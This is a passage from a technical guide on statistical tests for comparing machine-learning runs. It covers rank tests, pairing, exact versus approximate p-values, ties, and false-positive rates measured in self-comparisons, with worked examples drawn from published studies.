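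The rank-sum test also gives a confidence interval for the difference between A and B, provided their score distributions differ only by a shift. To find it, the researcher subtracts different constants from all of A's scores, repeats the test for each, and keeps the constants that the test does not reject. With six runs each and a 5% level, the interval extends from the sixth smallest to the sixth largest of the 36 pairwise differences between A's and B's scores. Here that is 0.11 to 0.81 points, close to Welch's 0.12 to 0.76. The matching point estimate is the median of the 36 differences, 0.425 points. According to the R Project manual, people commonly mistake this for the difference between the two medians, which is 0.46 here.

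### When the pairing is arbitrary

Nothing in the experiment links A's second run to B's second run. The twelve runs used twelve different seeds, and the order of the results file may reflect only the order in which the jobs finished. Suppose B's second and third runs had finished in the opposite order. The second difference would be 90.84 − 90.42 = 0.42 and the third 91.02 − 90.91 = 0.11. All six differences would favour A, and the p-value would be 2/64 = 0.031, so the same twelve scores would count as significant.

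There are 720 ways to pair six runs with six others, and they give four different p-values:

| Signed-rank p-value | Number of pairings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 288 | 40% |
| 0.063 | 288 | 40% |
| 0.094 | 96 | 13% |
| 0.156 | 48 | 7% |

The signed-rank test therefore has a 40% chance of giving a significant result, depending only on the arbitrary order of the files. The rank-sum test gives a p-value of 0.026 in every order, so it is the natural rank test for independent runs. Colas and colleagues treat the runs of two reinforcement-learning algorithms as unpaired, and their comparison of methods includes the rank-sum test but not the signed-rank test, although they recommend Welch's test. Reimers and Gurevych propose the rank-sum test for independent scores and the signed-rank test for matched ones.

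In their own experiment, however, Reimers and Gurevych applied the signed-rank test to two sets of 25 runs with independent seeds. This does not invalidate their result. If two approaches are identical and the pairing is unrelated to the scores, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the coin-toss argument still holds. An arbitrary pairing fixed in advance keeps the false-positive rate under control, but it adds randomness to the test's result with no benefit. Pairing can help when the two runs in a pair share something, such as a seed, that moves both scores in the same direction.

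A pairing chosen after seeing the scores is invalid. This can happen by accident, for example if a script sorts each approach's scores before saving them, so that the test pairs best with best and worst with worst. With six runs per approach, the two-sided signed-rank p-value is below 0.05 only when one approach leads in all six pairs. Sorting produces that result whenever any pairing could. Under the null hypothesis, the 12 scores can be ordered by approach in 924 equally likely ways. After sorting, A leads in every pair in 132 of these orders and B does in another 132, so the false-positive rate rises to 264/924, or 28.6%.

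### Exact p-values and the normal approximation

The p-values so far are exact, because they come from a full count of the equally likely arrangements. For large samples, software often replaces the count with a normal distribution. Under the null hypothesis, the sum *W* of the negative ranks and the rank-sum statistic *U* have these means and variances:

$$E(W) = \frac{n(n+1)}{4}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(W) = \frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{24},$$

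$$E(U) = \frac{n_A n_B}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(U) = \frac{n_A n_B(n_A+n_B+1)}{12}.$$

The approximation uses the number of standard deviations between the observed statistic and its mean to get a p-value from the normal distribution. Since rank sums change in steps and the normal distribution is smooth, many programs first apply a *continuity correction*, which moves the statistic half a step towards the mean.

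With enough data the two methods agree. The SciPy manual applies the signed-rank test to 15 height differences between cross-fertilised and self-fertilised corn plants, an example from Wilcoxon's paper. The exact p-value is 0.0413 and the approximate one is 0.0409. With the numbers of runs common in machine learning, the choice can change the verdict:

| Result | Exact | Normal, no correction | Normal, corrected |
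|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank, 5 pairs, all in favour of A | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Signed-rank, the 6 pairs in file order | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| Rank-sum, 3 runs each, all of A's above all of B's | 0.100 | 0.0495 | 0.081 |
| Rank-sum, the 6 runs each of A and B | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.031 |

In the first three rows, the uncorrected approximation gives a significant p-value even though the exact test cannot. A rank-sum p-value of 0.0495 from three runs per approach is a sign of this error.

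By default, statistical software mostly avoids the normal approximation for small samples. For untied scores, SciPy computes exact signed-rank p-values for up to 50 pairs. Its rank-sum function computes exact p-values only if one of the samples has at most eight scores, so for two sets of ten runs it uses the approximation, with a continuity correction. R computes exact p-values for samples of fewer than 50. If users select the approximation themselves, SciPy omits the continuity correction for the signed-rank test unless they request it.

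Some researchers instead run an ordinary t-test on the ranks, which goes wrong in a similar way. In simulations by Colas and colleagues with three normally distributed scores per algorithm and a true difference of two standard deviations, this "ranked t-test" found the difference in 63% of cases, against 37% for Welch's test and none for the rank-sum test. This advantage is spurious because the ranked t-test's p-value is too small. When all three scores of one algorithm exceed all three of the other, the test gives a p-value of 0.021, but identical algorithms produce such a result 10% of the time.

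### Ties and zero differences

Accuracy on a test set of 1,000 images can change only in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so different runs often get equal scores. Tied scores usually each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied. Rounding the twelve scores to one decimal (and 91.05 up to 91.1) gives each set one score of 90.9. These two scores occupy ranks 6 and 7, so both get 6.5. *U* falls from 32 to 31.5 because the tie counts as half a win.

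There are still 924 equally likely splits, but the possible rank sums have changed, so a table made for untied ranks no longer applies. Counting with the actual ranks gives 28/924 = 0.030. R has been able to do this since September 2025, when the R Project (2025) announced exact p-values for tied data in its development news. Earlier versions used the normal approximation for tied data. SciPy's rank-sum function still does so by default, which gives 0.037 for the rounded scores. If the user selects the exact method, SciPy ignores the ties without a warning. Its manual recommends a permutation test, which uses the actual ranks, when scores are tied and either sample has fewer than about ten scores.

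In the signed-rank test, two equal scores can also meet in one pair, and a difference of zero has no sign. Wilcoxon's advice was to discard such pairs. John Pratt showed in 1959 that this can have absurd consequences. His example has thirteen differences:

0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18.

Without the zero, the two-sided p-value is 0.034. Subtracting 0.5 from every difference makes each pair less favourable to the leading side, yet the p-value falls to 0.027, because the zero becomes −0.5 and is now ranked. Pratt proposed keeping zeros while assigning the ranks and dropping them only afterwards. With his method, the p-value is 0.024 for the original data and rises to 0.027 after the subtraction, as it should.

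SciPy discards zero differences by default, whereas R has followed Pratt in exact calculations since version 4.6.0. According to the R Project manual, R also does this in the normal approximation from version 4.7.0. The same scores can therefore give different p-values in Python and R. Under either rule, one tie among six pairs leaves only five signs, so even five wins for A give a p-value of 2/32 = 0.0625.

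Subtraction on a computer can also leave tiny rounding errors that break ties. In an example from the SciPy manual, three of four differences should have the same size, 0.05, but the computed values differ around the seventeenth decimal place. The test therefore gives them different ranks, and the one-sided p-value becomes 0.5625 instead of 0.5. The manual advises users to compute and round the differences before passing them to the test. In May 2026, the R Project (2026) changed R's default to rounding values to seven significant digits before ranking them.

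### The smallest possible p-value

A rank test can produce only as many p-values as its count of arrangements allows. The most extreme result, in which one approach wins everything, has a two-sided p-value of

$$\frac{2}{2^n} \text{ (signed-rank)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}} \text{ (rank-sum)}$$

with *n* runs per approach and no ties. If this number exceeds 0.05, the test cannot reject at the 5% level, however large the gap between the approaches. If it is smaller, the test can reject, but usually less often than the nominal level permits. With six pairs, for example, the two smallest signed-rank p-values are 0.031 and 0.0625. Only the smaller one counts as significant, so a test at a nominal 5% has an actual false-positive rate of 3.1%.

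| Runs per approach | Signed-rank: smallest p | Signed-rank: actual level at nominal 5% | Rank-sum: smallest p | Rank-sum: actual level at nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | cannot reject | 0.10 | cannot reject |
| 4 | 0.125 | cannot reject | 0.029 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.063 | cannot reject | 0.0079 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 3.1% | 0.0022 | 4.1% |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 3.9% | 0.00016 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 4.9% | 0.00001 | 4.3% |

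The actual level is the largest possible p-value under 0.05, and it does not rise steadily with the number of runs. For the rank-sum test, it is 0.0499 with eight runs per approach and 0.043 with ten.

With the same number of runs, the rank-sum test can reach lower p-values than the signed-rank test because there are more ways to split the pooled scores into two groups than there are sign patterns. Five runs per approach, a common choice in machine learning, give 252 splits but only 32 sign patterns. A researcher who pairs those runs arbitrarily and uses the signed-rank test cannot get a two-sided p-value below 0.05, even if every run of A beats every run of B. The rank-sum test would give p = 0.0079 for those scores.

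Reimers and Gurevych, citing a psychology textbook by Sani and Todman, advise at least six models for significance at 0.05 in a two-sided signed-rank test, and at least eight for 0.01. These minimums follow from the smallest possible p-value with n pairs, 2/2ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 6 and below 0.01 at n = 8. They make rejection possible, but not necessarily likely. With six pairs, A has to win every one for significance at 0.05. If A has a 90% chance of winning each pair, it wins all six only 53% of the time.

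They also propose that participants in shared tasks submit at least six models each. But models from different teams have no natural pairing, so the rank-sum test suits them better. It can reach significance at the 0.05 level with only four models per team, and at the 0.01 level with five.

These minimums rise when a researcher makes several comparisons. Colas and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the nominal level by the number of comparisons to limit the risk of even one false positive. Comparing a new approach with ten baselines then requires a p-value of 0.005 or less in each comparison. Reaching that level takes at least nine pairs in a signed-rank test, or six runs per approach in a rank-sum test.

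Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, which used three runs per method. Their method saves computation by skipping weight updates for training examples whose loss has settled. They could pair runs by seed because methods with the same seed started from the same weights and received the data in the same order. They used a sign test, whose smallest p-value with three pairs is 2/8 = 0.25, the same as for the signed-rank test. In their main setting, the method skipped 53.6 percentage points more of the update computations than full training (95% confidence interval 52.9 to 54.3), and accuracy changed by −0.18 points (interval −0.59 to 0.23). Each difference had the same sign in all three seeds, so both had a p-value of 0.25, even though the interval for accuracy includes zero and the interval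 for skipped computations is far from it. Shoeb and colleagues called neither result significant, because a sign test on three seeds cannot produce a significant result.

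## Comparing an approach with itself: measured false-positive rates

When both groups of runs come from the same approach, the null hypotheses of all three tests are true. The two score distributions have the same mean, the differences within pairs are symmetric around zero, and every split of the pooled ranks is equally likely. Each test should reject in at most about 5% of comparisons, and a clearly higher rate points to a fault in the test or in how it was applied. A short proof gives an upper limit on this rate for the two rank tests, but Welch's test has no such proof, so its rate has to be measured in experiments.

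### What theory guarantees

Let *X* and *Y* be the scores of two independent runs of one approach, and let *D* = *X* − *Y*. Since both runs come from the same distribution, exchanging their names changes nothing:

$$P(D \ge t) = P(X - Y \ge t) = P(Y - X \ge t) = P(D \le -t).$$

The difference is therefore symmetric around zero, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Suppose nine runs in ten score about 91 and the tenth fails and scores 60. The scores are very skewed, but the difference is as likely to be about +31 (only the second run fails) as about −31 (only the first run fails). Each has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

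Given the sizes of the differences, their signs thus behave like tosses of a fair coin, which is the assumption behind the exact signed-rank p-value. It follows that for every nominal level α,

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

The rank-sum test has the same guarantee for a similar reason. If all 2*n* runs are independent and come from one distribution, the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Every way of dividing the scores into two groups of *n* is then equally likely too, and the test counts these divisions.

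The guarantee holds only for exact p-values. With the uncorrected normal approximation, the false-positive rate is 6.25% for the signed-rank test with five pairs and 10% for the rank-sum test with three runs per side.

Welch's test takes its critical values from the t-distribution, so its false-positive rate depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores are normally distributed and both sides have the same number of runs, the rate cannot exceed 5% when an approach is compared with itself. Student's test has a false-positive rate of exactly 5% in that case. Welch's test computes the same t statistic but never uses more degrees of freedom, so it rejects only when Student's test also does.

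Other distribution shapes can break this limit. For example, an approach's runs might end up in one of two tight clusters, near 85 or near 91, with equal probability. With two runs per side, there is a 1 in 8 chance that one side's runs both land in one cluster and the other side's runs both land in the other. The standard error is then very small, t is very large, and Welch's test rejects. Its false-positive rate is therefore at least 12.5%, more than twice the nominal level. With three runs per side, the chance of such a split is only 1 in 32, and the rate falls to about 3%.

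### Twenty-five runs per side

Reimers and Gurevych evaluated both tests on the taggers whose single runs had differed "significantly" in 10.7% to 34.5% of cases. They compared 25 models from one half of their collection with 25 from the other. They used Welch's test to compare the means and the signed-rank test to assess which approach is more likely to produce the better model. Every model had its own seed, and the nominal significance level was 5%.

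| Task | Welch's test | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005, entities | 4.68% | 4.86% |
| ACE 2005, events | 4.72% | 4.67% |
| CoNLL 2000, phrase chunks | 4.60% | 4.86% |
| CoNLL 2003, English names | 5.18% | 5.01% |
| CoNLL 2003, German names | 4.83% | 4.78% |
| GermEval 2014, German names | 4.91% | 4.74% |
| TempEval 3, events | 4.72% | 5.03% |

All fourteen rates are close to 5%. How close they should be depends on the number of comparisons behind each rate, which the paper does not state. A rate *r* measured on *R* independent comparisons has a standard error of

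$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{R}}.$$

When a test's false-positive rate is 5%, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and 0.22 points with 10,000. A perfectly calibrated test would therefore usually have a measured rate between 3.6% and 6.4% with 1,000 comparisons, and between 4.6% and 5.4% with 10,000.

A rate such as 4.68% cannot come from exactly 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, which would produce multiples of 0.1% and 0.05% respectively. With 50,000 models per side, 2,000 is the most comparisons possible if each model is used only once. Reimers and Gurevych must therefore have used models in more than one comparison.

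With 25 pairs, the signed-rank test has an exact false-positive rate of 4.8% for every task, because the rate depends only on the count of sign patterns. The seven measured rates average 4.85% and typically differ from 4.8% by about 0.12 percentage points. With 1,000 independent comparisons per task, they should typically differ by about 0.7 points. The smaller scatter suggests at least 10,000 comparisons per task, although comparisons that share models are not fully independent.

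If each rate rests on 10,000 comparisons, the table rules out a false-positive rate of 6% for Welch's test on any of the seven tasks. It cannot show which of the two tests is better calibrated, because the largest gap between them on a single task, 0.31 percentage points, is within sampling error. Welch's rates average 4.81%, a little more than two standard errors below 5%, so the test may have been very slightly conservative.

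Welch's test is also easier to justify with 25 runs per side, since an average of 25 scores is nearly normal even if single scores are not. Reimers and Gurevych report no false-positive rates for fewer runs, and few researchers can do 25. Their experiment supports using either test with 25 runs per side but provides little evidence about comparisons with five.

### Five to twenty runs per side

Simulating scores makes it possible to study small samples with little compute. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) did this in *deep-significance*, which presents a software package for comparing neural networks, by checking several tests on samples from known distributions. They drew both groups from the same distribution, applied each test at a nominal 5% level, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. The table shows their results for normal scores and for scores from a Laplace distribution,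 which is also symmetric but has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

| Scores | Runs per side | Student's t-test | Signed-rank | Rank-sum | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 4.8% | 2.9% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Normal | 10 | 5.5% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| Normal | 15 | 5.9% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Normal | 20 | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Laplace | 5 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 6.6% | 11.0% |
| Laplace | 10 | 5.9% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
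| Laplace | 15 | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Laplace | 20 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

The signed-rank test can have a 2.9% false-positive rate with five runs because Ulmer and colleagues define their tests as one-sided, with the null hypothesis that A is no better than B. A two-sided signed-rank test with five pairs cannot reject at the 5% level. The one-sided test rejects only when all five differences favour A, because the next smallest p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. Its exact false-positive rate is therefore 1/32, or 3.1%. For 10, 15 and 20 pairs, the exact one-sided rates are 4.2%, 4.7% and 4.9%.

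The same reasoning applies to the Laplace row for five runs. The exact false-positive rates there are 3.1% for the signed-rank test and 4.8% for the rank-sum test. The measured rates, 4.6% and 6.6%, are each about 2.7 standard errors too high. Heavy tails cannot be the cause, because the exact rates do not depend on the distribution. The most likely explanation is an unlucky batch of simulated samples, which would raise several figures in the row together if all the tests used it.

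Ulmer and colleagues used Student's t-test, but their results also say something about Welch's. With equal group sizes, Welch's test rejects only when Student's test does, so on the same samples its rate would have been no higher than the 4.4% to 5.9% in the table. For normal and Laplace scores, then, five runs per side are enough to keep Welch's test close to its nominal level or below it. (For a mixture of two normal distributions, the unpaired tests rejected in only about 1% of simulations or fewer, probably because the two groups were not independent. A later section returns to this.)

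A low false-positive rate is not enough to recommend a test, because the test may also miss real differences. The package's main test, *almost stochastic order*, measures how far one score distribution lies above the other over its whole range. At the threshold that Ulmer and colleagues recommend, it rejected the null hypothesis in 2.8% of self-comparisons with 20 normal scores per side, compared with 4.6% for Student's t-test. When they shifted one group up by a third of a standard deviation, it detected the difference in 15.2% of simulations, compared with 26.8% for Student's t-test.

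### Why the bootstrap rejects too often

The bootstrap in the last column resamples runs rather than test items. It usually draws *n* scores with replacement from each group, computes the difference between the two averages, and repeats this about 1,000 times. It rejects the null hypothesis if the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero. It performs worse than Welch's test when there are few runs, though many researchers like it because it does not assume normally distributed scores.

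The failure is easiest to see with two runs per side, where subtracting each of B's scores from each of A's gives four differences. Knopov and Shvai show that the 95% interval spans all four, so it excludes zero whenever both runs of one side beat both runs of the other. When all four scores come from one distribution, this happens in 2 of the 6 possible arrangements, so the false-positive rate is 33%.

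With more runs, two errors remain. The bootstrap underestimates the variance of an average by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, and it makes no allowance for the uncertainty of that estimate, as the t-distribution does. For normal scores, it behaves roughly like a t-test with a critical value of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

With five runs per side, the effective critical value of t is 1.75, compared with 2.31 for Student's test, so the false-positive rate is about 12%. It falls to about 8% with 10 runs, 6% with 20 and 5.5% with 50. The one-sided calculation gives 9% for five runs, in line with the 8.5% and 11.0% that Ulmer and colleagues measured.

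In their 2019 guide for reinforcement learning, Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs. They had earlier set the limit at 20. The inflation in the false-positive rate shrinks gradually with more runs, so either limit depends on how much inflation a researcher will accept.

### Six tests on three kinds of score

The 2019 guide compares six tests: Student's, Welch's, the rank-sum test, a t-test on ranks, the bootstrap and a permutation test. Colas and colleagues drew scores from three distributions, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1: a normal, a skewed log-normal, and one with two peaks of equal weight. They also used 192 real training runs from each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

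For each test, pair of distributions and sample size, the guide repeatedly drew two groups with the same centre and recorded whether the test rejected at the 5% level. The centre was the median for the two rank-based tests and the mean for the others, which makes no difference when the two distributions are identical. The main text gives 1,000 repetitions per setting and the appendix gives 10,000, for standard errors of 0.7 and 0.2 percentage points. The code is in the guide's GitHub repository, *rl_stats* by ccolas, and one command reruns the case of identical distributions.

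When both groups came from the same distribution, the bootstrap had a very high false-positive rate unless there were more than 40 runs per side. The permutation test and the t-test on ranks had high rates with fewer than five runs per side. Colas and colleagues do not single out any other test in this setting, and the pattern was similar for all three distribution shapes. The guide shows these rates only as curves, so the ordering of the tests is more reliable than any exact figure.

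### A permutation test that rejects too easily

The result for the permutation test is surprising, because the exchangeability argument applies to it as well. The test pools the scores, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and compares the gap between the group averages in each split with the observed gap. Its p-value is the share of splits whose gap is *at least as large* as the observed one. If the two approaches are identical, all splits are equally likely, so the test's false-positive rate cannot exceed its nominal level.

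With two runs per side, a correct permutation test cannot reject at any significance level below 1/3. There are six ways to assign the four scores to groups A and B. Swapping A and B leaves the absolute gap unchanged, so at least two of the six assignments have a gap as large as the observed one, and the p-value is at least 2/6.

Yet in the guide's table of power, the permutation test with two runs per side detects a difference of half a standard deviation between normal distributions in 30.0% of simulations. The rule that Colas and colleagues describe does not produce this figure. It rejects if more than 95% of the reassignments have a smaller gap than the observed one, and with two runs per side, at most 4 of the 6 reassignments do.

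The figure would make sense if the code counts only reassignments with a gap *strictly larger* than the observed one. Under this rule, when both runs of one algorithm beat both runs of the other, no reassignment counts, so the p-value is zero and the test rejects. For normal scores with means half a standard deviation apart, the better algorithm wins in this way with a probability of 29.9%. For a full standard deviation, the probability is 46.3%, close to the 46.1% that the guide reports. This comparison assumes that the table counts only rejections in favour of the better algorithm.

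For identical approaches, the two ways of counting have these false-positive rates at a nominal 5%:

| Runs per side | Distinct absolute gaps | Gap "at least as large" | Gap "strictly larger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 126 | 4.8% | 5.6% |

With three runs per side, for example, the ten possible gaps are equally likely to be observed. Counting only strictly larger gaps gives the largest gap a p-value of zero, so the test rejects in one self-comparison out of ten. With five runs per side, the inflation nearly disappears, which is consistent with the guide's report of high false-positive rates below five runs.

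Colas and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the permutation test with fewer than ten runs. If strict counting caused their result, the warning applies to that way of counting and not to permutation tests in general. Researchers can check their own permutation test code for this error by applying it to two runs per side, where any p-value below 1/3 means the code is wrong.

### Real training runs

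Real score distributions are less regular than simulated ones. Colas and colleagues begin their 2018 tutorial by comparing two reinforcement-learning algorithms that were actually the same code with different seeds, each run five times on a simulated running task. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points of reward.

To measure the false-positive rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, drew two random groups of *n* runs from them, and tested the difference, repeating this for every *n* from 2 to 21. With five runs per group, the false-positive rate was around 10% for the bootstrap and slightly more than 5% for Welch's test. They suspect that Welch's test exceeded 5% because of the distribution of the scores, whose histogram seemed to have two peaks. They recommend setting the nominal level below 5% to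 keep the actual rate under 5%.

These results come from one set of 42 runs. With 21 runs per side, every split uses all of them, so the measured rate describes those 42 scores rather than new runs of the algorithm. A small excess over 5% could therefore be specific to this sample.

Knopov and Shvai used a much larger collection, a public set of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. The classifiers' accuracy averages 48.7% with a standard deviation of 1.36 points, and a minority of seeds do markedly worse than the rest. Knopov and Shvai drew two non-overlapping groups of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 or 50 runs each, and repeated each draw 5,000 times.

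Knopov and Shvai also measured the false-positive rate of their equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the approaches differ by at least a set margin δ. To make this null hypothesis true, they shifted all scores in one group up or down by exactly δ. They tested margins of 1 and 1.73 percentage points, which gave 28 combinations of margin, direction and number of runs. The highest false-positive rate was 5.5%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Even if every true rate were exactly 5%, the highest of 28 measurements would usually be about that large.

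This is good news for Welch's test, because the equivalence test consists of two one-sided Welch tests:

- The first has to reject "A is worse than B by δ or more".
- The second has to reject "A is better than B by δ or more".

Suppose A really is better by exactly δ. The second statement is then true, and a calibrated Welch test rejects it in 5% of cases. But the equivalence test makes an error only if it rejects the first statement in the same experiment, so

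$$P(\text{both reject}) \le P(\text{second test rejects}).$$

The two sides are nearly equal with many runs, because the first statement is then easy to reject, but they can differ greatly with few runs. To show equivalence, a 90% confidence interval must fit entirely between −δ and δ. For scores with a standard deviation of 1.36 points, that interval typically extends about 4 points in each direction with two runs per group and 1.6 points with five, so it is usually too wide for a margin of 1 point. The equivalence test then almost never rejects, even if the second Welch test on its own rejects far more often than it should.

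The low rates with two or three runs are therefore weak evidence that Welch's test is calibrated for such small groups. The interval is only about ±0.7 percentage points with 20 runs and ±0.45 with 50, so these results are stronger evidence about how Welch's test behaves on scores that are far from normal. They come from one-sided tests at 5%, which use a less extreme part of the t-distribution than the usual two-sided test at 5%, because the two-sided test puts 2.5% in each tail.

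The evidence that Welch's test is calibrated is strong for 20 or more runs per side and reasonable for five, where it comes mainly from simulations with well-behaved scores. None of it shows that the test is calibrated with two or three runs per side.

### How to run a self-comparison

A researcher who plans to compare many variants on one training pipeline can measure the rate directly. The procedure below follows the one in the 2018 tutorial:

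1. Train one approach, usually the cheaper baseline, at least 2*n* times with different seeds, where *n* is the number of runs per side in the planned comparisons.
2. Draw two groups of *n* runs at random, with no run in both groups and none drawn twice.
3. Apply the planned test with the same software, settings and nominal level as in the real comparison.
4. Repeat the last two steps 1,000 times or more, and record the share of rejections.

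Every random step that varies between runs in the real comparison, such as the initial weights, the data order and any random part of the evaluation, must also vary when an approach is compared with itself. Each run also needs its own seed, because groups that reuse the same seeds are not independent.

A rank test can be used to check the code because its correct false-positive rate is known. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, few enough to try them all. If no scores are tied, the exact two-sided rank-sum test rejects at the 5% level in 8 of them, or 3.2%, whatever the scores are. Any other count means there is a mistake, such as a one-sided setting or an unsuitable approximation. For the signed-rank test, the check can also catch a script that sorts the scores before pairing them.

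For Welch's test, the precision of the measured false-positive rate depends mainly on the number of runs and much less on the number of splits. Forty runs allow only four comparisons of five against five without reusing a run. Drawing 10,000 random splits reduces the effect of any particular split, but all of them still come from the same forty scores. Knopov and Shvai note that when they resample from small collections, the uncertainty about the score distribution may exceed the reported standard errors. Rare failures are a particular problem because, if one run in a hundred fails badly, a set of forty has a 67% chance of containing no failures.

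Measuring the false-positive rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 independent comparisons, or 18,000 training runs with five runs per side. That is feasible for small taggers and image classifiers but not for most other models. A self-comparison with a few dozen runs can still reveal large errors, such as a bootstrap that rejects in 12% of cases or a faulty permutation test.

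Splitting the baseline's runs at random also cannot reveal differences between batches of runs. If the baseline ran last year on older hardware and the new approach runs on a new cluster, a change in software or numerical precision could shift all of one approach's scores. A better check is to retrain the baseline several times in the new environment and compare those runs with the old ones.

It is worth recording the gaps between group averages as well as the p-values, because they show how large a lead chance alone can produce. Reimers and Gurevych did this for their taggers. The table gives the gap in F1 points that only 5% of self-comparisons exceeded:

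| Runs per side | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2000, phrase chunks | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| CoNLL 2003, English names | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| ACE 2005, events | 4.32 | 2.41 | 1.93 | 1.39 | 0.97 |

On the English name task, two identical taggers would rarely differ by half a point with five runs per side. On the ACE event task, identical taggers often differ by that much, and even with 20 runs per side there is a 5% chance that they differ by nearly a full point.

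## What the normality assumption requires, and whether scores meet it

Urbano (2026) argues in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* that the normality assumption of the paired t-test applies to the average, not the raw scores. Researchers often believe that they can use Welch's test only if their scores are normal, and that otherwise they need a Wilcoxon test. Urbano traces this belief among researchers who evaluate search engines to statistics textbooks. Of the 25 textbooks Urbano reviewed, five apply the assumption to the raw scores and only two apply it to the average.

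The belief mixes up three statements:

- Single scores follow a normal distribution.
- The average of *n* scores is close to normal.
- When the true means are equal, the t statistic exceeds its critical value in about 5% of comparisons.

The false-positive rate depends only on how the t statistic behaves.

### How t can behave well when scores are not normal

By the central limit theorem, the average of *n* independent scores approaches a normal distribution as *n* grows, whatever the distribution of single scores, provided their variance is finite. *Skewness* measures asymmetry and is usually negative when the long tail is on the low side. *Excess kurtosis* measures how heavy the tails are. Both are zero for a normal distribution, so we can use them to track how fast the average approaches one. If single scores have skewness γ and excess kurtosis κ, the average of *n* scores has skewness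 γ/√*n* and excess kurtosis κ/*n*.

Welch's test uses the gap between two averages, and in a gap the skew can cancel. A low tail in A's scores pulls the gap down, while a low tail in B's scores pushes it up. The asymmetry of the gap is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma_A\sigma_A^3}{n_A^2}-\frac{\gamma_B\sigma_B^3}{n_B^2},$$

which is zero if both approaches have the same skewness, spread and number of runs. Excess kurtosis does not cancel, but it halves to κ/2*n*. The table applies these formulas to a skewness of −1.80 and an excess kurtosis of 5.40, which Knopov and Shvai measured on their collection of 1,000 small image classifiers.

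| Runs per side | Skewness of one average | Excess kurtosis of one average | Skewness of the gap | Excess kurtosis of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.80 | 5.40 | 0 | 2.70 |
| 5 | −0.80 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 10 | −0.57 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 25 | −0.36 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.11 |

With unequal numbers of runs, part of the skew remains. For five runs of A and twenty of B, the gap has a skewness of −0.54.

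The t statistic also contains an estimated standard error. In normal samples the average and the standard deviation are independent, but in skewed samples they are linked, because one very low score both lowers the average and raises the standard deviation. If A and B have equal shapes, spreads and numbers of runs, these effects cancel and t stays symmetric around zero, although its tails can still be lighter or heavier than those of the t-distribution. Urbano's rule that only the average has to be near normal is therefore sound for large samples but incomplete for five runs.

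The average of five runs can be far from normally distributed. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each run of either approach has a 90% chance of scoring close to 91, with a small normal scatter, and a 10% chance of failing and scoring 60. The average of five runs is then about 91 with a probability of 59%, about 85 with a probability of 33%, and lower otherwise.

Welch's test nevertheless gives few false positives. If one of A's five runs fails and none of B's do, the failure lowers A's average by 31/5 = 6.2 points, but it also raises the standard error to about 6.2 points. The t statistic is therefore close to −1, whatever the number of runs. Two or three failures on one side and none on the other give t a magnitude of about 1.6 or 2.4, short of the critical value of 2.78. In practice the test can reject only if no run fails on either side, which happens in 35% of comparisons, and it then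 rejects about 5% of the time, so its false-positive rate is below 2%.

A single failed run also reduces the test's power, leaving it almost no chance of detecting a half-point difference between the successful runs. Heavy tails usually make Welch's test conservative in this way. Tight clusters can instead make it reject too often. The scores split evenly between 85 and 91, for example, gave a false-positive rate of at least 12.5% with two runs per side.

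### What real score distributions look like

Knopov and Shvai measured the shape of four sets of scores. One set comes from the collection of image classifiers. The other three come from the 25 MultiBERTs models, adapted to three language tasks. In RTE and MNLI, the model judges whether one text follows from another, and in SST-2, it judges whether a film review is positive.

| Scores | Runs | Test items | Standard deviation (points) | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
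|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.36 | −1.80 | 5.40 |
| RTE | 25 | 277 | 6.09 | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| SST-2 | 25 | 872 | 0.49 | −0.43 | 0.14 |
| MNLI | 25 | 9,815 | 0.21 | 0.38 | −0.33 |

The image classifiers' scores have a long lower tail. The worst tenth of seeds scored at least about 2 points below the median, and the worst seed scored 8 points below. If the scores were normal with the same standard deviation, the lowest of 1,000 would typically be about 4.4 points below the median.

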